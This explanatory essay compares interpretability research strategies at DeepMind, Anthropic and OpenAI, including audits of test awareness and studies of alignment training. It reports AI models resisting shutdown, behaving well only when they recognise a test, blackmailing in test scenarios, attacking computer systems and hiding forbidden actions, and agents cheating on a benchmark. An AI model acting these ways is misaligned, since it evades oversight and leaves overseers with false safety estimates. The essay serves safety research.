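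The team never had to look inside the model. They advise trying the simplest methods first, even when a researcher chose the problem because it seemed to need an elaborate one. Their explanation may not apply to other systems, though, since researchers at another organisation found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

This is backchaining with an early check on the step closest to current work. A proxy task can fail within weeks, whereas MIRI spent about four years on its 2017 research line. But the check covers only that step, so an experiment on Gemini doesn't show whether the North Star was well chosen or whether reaching it would prevent a catastrophe.

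The team also accepts that some important problems have no good proxy yet, and usually advises waiting for more capable models. Waiting made sense for test awareness, because people had predicted it for years but saw little of it before 2025. Waiting is riskier for a problem that might first appear in a model capable of serious harm.

### The test that Claude recognised

The team's main example is a pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Lindsey's group at Anthropic. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing when it was being tested, and when it did, it chose the most ethical action available.

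Lindsey's group recorded a model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a conversation with a real user. The difference between the two sets of activations is a steering vector. Subtracting it while the model runs makes the model less likely to process a prompt as a test.

In a hypothetical model with two neurons, if the test prompt gives activations of (0.8, 0.3) and the other prompt gives (0.2, 0.3), the difference is (0.6, 0). Subtracting this from a new activation of (0.7, 0.5) leaves (0.1, 0.5), so the first neuron, which responded to the test, is nearly inactive and the second is unchanged.

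With the vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. This figure could be too low, because the method only partly suppressed the model's awareness that it was being tested. It could also be too high if the vector contained something related to bad behaviour and subtracting it made the model behave worse. The DeepMind team doubts this but thinks it is important to check. One way would be to subtract the same vector in situations the model already believes are real. If misbehaviour rose there too, the subtraction would be doing more than reducing the model's awareness of being tested.

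The audit raised the estimate from 0% to 8%. This did not itself make Sonnet 4.5 any safer, but it lowers the risk if somebody acts on the higher figure, for example by training later models differently. A company that believed the 0% figure would have had no reason to act.

The audit is less clear evidence for planning backwards. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents it as a project that starts from a theory of change, but also as an example of Lindsey's own approach, which is to take an interesting behaviour, try things until it makes sense, and use an objective task mainly as a final check. If the audit happened that way, the neat three-step version is a mild case of fake backchaining. The result is just as useful, but it is better evidence for testing one's conclusions than for planning from the goal.

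### Would the method have stopped Newton?

Richard Ngo, a critic of RLHF, objected to the DeepMind team's method soon after the team published it. He argued that curiosity drives many of the most important scientific contributions, and that it is nearly impossible to give a theory of change in advance for the greatest of them. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

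The team wants its research to pay off in about ten years and particularly values work that would help within two to five. A ten-year deadline would have excluded most of the undirected research in TRACES. But Newton and Darwin, like the innovations in that study, are known successes, and many other people followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing.

Ngo's example also combines the requirement that researchers test their ideas with the requirement that they first explain how the ideas will help. A requirement to test his ideas would not have stopped Newton, since his theory allowed Edmond Halley to predict correctly that a comet would return in about 1758. But Newton could not have predicted communications satellites, so having to explain first how his theory would help might have stopped him.

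He also complained more broadly that many AI safety researchers now aim only for small improvements and no longer try to solve the problem. He later said he had mostly meant other parts of the field. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that some people think small improvements can substantially reduce the risk, and that the vast majority of progress happens that way.

The arithmetic supports Shah if the improvements work independently. Twenty measures that each remove 5% of the remaining risk would together remove 64% of the original risk. But if a sufficiently capable system could get around all of them in the same way, such as by recognising every test, twenty measures might reduce the risk little more than one would. Shah and Ngo therefore disagree partly about how closely the most dangerous systems will resemble today's.

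Wei Dai agreed that curiosity leads to important discoveries, but saw that as part of the danger. He suggested that curiosity had been the main driver of AI progress until recently, and so had helped create the risk. He would hesitate to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity, and thought some of his own interests, such as early cryptocurrency, might have done more harm than good. Ngo answered that AI researchers had spent the field's first few decades trying to understand thinking, but with deep learning had set this aside to improve measurable scores. He admitted that such explanations are easy to fit to events afterwards.

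The DeepMind team leaves room for curiosity. It recommends exploring freely in a promising setting, such as the records of a new model's training, for a period fixed in advance, and aims for two weeks. After that, the researcher looks for a task that would show whether a discovery is real, and normally drops the idea if no such task exists. The researcher should extend the exploration no more than once, again with a time limit.

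Whether this helps depends on how quickly a good idea shows promise. Suppose one idea in 20 is good, and proving a good one takes 26 weeks. A researcher who gives every idea the full 26 weeks needs an average of 520 weeks per success. The table shows what happens if they drop any idea that looks unpromising after two weeks, assuming that bad ideas never look promising.

| Chance that a good idea shows promise within two weeks | Average weeks per success |
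|---|---|
| 50% | 104 |
| 20% | 224 |
| 8% | 524 |
| 5% | 824 |

The limit saves a great deal of time even if it discards four-fifths of the good ideas. It is a mistake only if more than about nine in ten good ideas look hopeless at first. That may well be true of the greatest discoveries. If so, a field that applied the limit everywhere would have more successes but fewer breakthroughs.

The team concedes that this might be true, and its members disagree about how much undirected work there should be. They recommend their method for the next researcher, not for everyone, because they think basic science attracts too many people. This reason weakens as more teams follow the advice, but rough counts are consistent with it. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse engineering models, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*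 (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 work on pragmatic interpretability.

### Understanding the whole machine

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal in December 2025. He argued that a programmer can sometimes remove a bug by trying changes until it disappears, but one who understands the bug knows whether it will come back. He also argued that ambitious work does get feedback, because researchers can look for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that performs a task, and check it by disabling everything else. His own group had trained small language models with most of their connections removed, and found much simpler circuits in them.

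That is a better measure than reconstruction accuracy because it lets researchers discover when they are wrong about a circuit. It does not show that the same approach will work on a model many thousands of times larger, or that the circuits would reveal deception. The DeepMind team would judge ambitious work, like any other, by its results on practical tasks.

In October 2026, ambitious interpretability research produced a result that surprised many people. *I Can See Everything*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a report by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who studied individual neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and Cammarata counted each direction separately. He reported that roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and he could not yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%. If that holds up, researchers were wrong to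 think that most neurons make sense only in combination.

Part of the discovery came from Cammarata looking again at old evidence, which he would not have done by following a theory of change. One neuron in an image classifier had puzzled researchers for years because it responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata spent a few seconds wondering what the pictures had in common and saw that the neuron was detecting a V shape.

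Cammarata also argues that it may be easier to understand a whole network than to pick out one concept, such as deception, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. If so, starting from the safety problem and looking only for the relevant part is harder. Mowshowitz considers the finding important but thinks some people overstated it. An earlier figure of 1.7% for understandable neurons is not comparable with the 90% figure, and knowing a neuron's main function is far from enough to predict what the model will do.

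Another critic objected in 2026 that the pragmatic approach puts interpretability researchers at a disadvantage, because they do the extra work of studying a model's internals but then have to beat simpler methods that skip it. Projects survive if they improved a score, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The critic thinks a researcher should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the score, because trying to do both usually ends in only improving the score.

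The critic's main example is a tool from Anthropic, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They warn that the first copy could describe things that aren't in the activation, and that nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which part of the description. The critic concludes that the tool does not give real understanding and might also mislead people about safety.

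The second half of that conclusion looks too strong. In a benchmark where AI agents investigate a model with planted faults, agents did better with the tool than without it. The tool also found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test but did not say so, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed them by other methods. The researchers trained the tool to improve reconstruction, the same kind of score from which the DeepMind team had learned so little, but they did not rely on that score to judge whether the tool worked.

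The general worry, that a team can succeed at a proxy task without understanding the model, is harder to dismiss. A proxy task can measure understanding, as when one group of researchers gives a model a hidden goal and another tries to discover it. But in the best-known exercise of this kind, some solutions amounted to searching the training data for suspicious documents. A team that cared only about finding the goal would reasonably have stopped there.

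### Anthropic's shorter horizon

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team had aimed to understand models completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team had moved over the past year towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, a much shorter horizon than DeepMind's ten years.

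Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what models have started to do.

- Models may be doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems silently, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If people can't rely on reading a model's reasoning, they will need monitors that inspect its activations.
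- AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking at the time, and its own account may not be reliable.
- Alignment training often generalises poorly. Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow settings, so the team wants to predict what a round of training will do.

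The team still does some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from training. It also studies models at different levels of abstraction, so an explanation no longer has to begin with a model's smallest parts.

Each of these reasons starts from a present difficulty, so the backward chains are short. A company that wants to know why its model attacked a stranger's computer doesn't need a theory about the next 20 years. But present difficulties could take up all the team's time. Activation monitors that work on this year's models might fail on a later one for reasons that only slower research would have uncovered.

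Both teams also made their choices at companies that are releasing new models. DeepMind's researchers say they have a lot of freedom and did not change course to prove themselves useful to Google. Even so, a university group without access to the newest models or an incident to investigate has different advantages and might sensibly choose slower work.

### When a better score means a better model

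Choosing work by a proxy makes sense only if success on the proxy carries over to something else. Two studies from 2026 tested this for alignment training. In one, *Teaching Claude Why*, training on advice about ethical dilemmas improved Claude Sonnet 4 more than training on imitations of the tests. Kutasov and colleagues also tried better and larger sets of imitations, and the table compares all the training sets on the three fictional tests and the separate audit. Tokens are the short pieces of text that make up training data.

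| Training | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests | Separate audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% | Starting point |
| Imitations of the tests, with the model refusing to misbehave | 30 million | 15% | No real gain |
| The same situations, with the model also explaining its values | about 30 million | 3% | No real gain |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% | No real gain |
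| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about the same as the row above | Best result |

Judged by the tests alone, progress was steady, from 22% to 1%. The last two methods did equally well on the tests, but only one helped much elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that training on imitations is harmful in one respect, because it removes a warning sign without removing much of the problem.

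The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the company's statement of Claude's values, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The researchers think the model learned reasons from the advice, whereas it had mainly learned a response from the imitations.

Researchers can no longer use the old test to distinguish between these methods, because models trained with and without imitations of the test all get perfect scores. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in up to 96% of runs, and that no model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has done so. Haiku 4.5 was trained on such imitations, and later models were not.

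The other study had a more encouraging result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten faults to fix in small language models, including flattery, deception and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the benchmark questions and did not know that the researchers had kept back another benchmark for each fault.

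For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a perfect score is 100%, a rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these figures, which is zero if any of them is zero, so they could not succeed by fixing a fault in only one form. For example, a method that achieved 0.9 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third would have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

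For all ten faults, the top method improved the model's score on the benchmark the agents had not known about. If the methods had done nothing and each result had been a coin toss, the chance of ten improvements would be about one in 1,000. The gains also appeared in models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all of a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

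That last result helps reconcile the two studies. The imitations in *Teaching Claude Why* all had much the same structure, so a model could learn it. Chen and colleagues' agents had to satisfy several different benchmarks without training on any of them, which left fewer ways to raise the score without fixing the fault. Researchers choosing proxies should therefore use several that would fail in different ways, and keep one back as a check.

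AI agents may also change which part of the work people should do. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting from a human idea did not help them. The comparison was unfair to the humans, who could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150. If agents can do most of the work of raising a score, deciding what to measure becomes a larger part of people's contribution.

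A hidden benchmark is still only another proxy. An earlier Anthropic study gave agents a different problem, in which a strong model must learn from a weaker one's unreliable answers. A score of 1 meant matching a model trained on the correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes tests of the agents' two best methods on new kinds of task. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the better one scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on code, and the gains disappeared in production. Some agents had also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and used that instead of learning from the weaker model.

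OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about what a test is meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The researchers had expected the opposite. The tests therefore gave the wrong level of misbehaviour, but they were still useful for choosing between models, because models that did better on them also tended to do better in real use.

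Sonnet 4.5 shows how even the ranking could fail. Suppose one model misbehaves 4% of the time and never recognises a test, so it scores 4%. Another misbehaves 8% of the time in situations it treats as real, but it recognises three-quarters of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, so it scores 2%. A company that trusted the ranking would release the second model, which is more dangerous.
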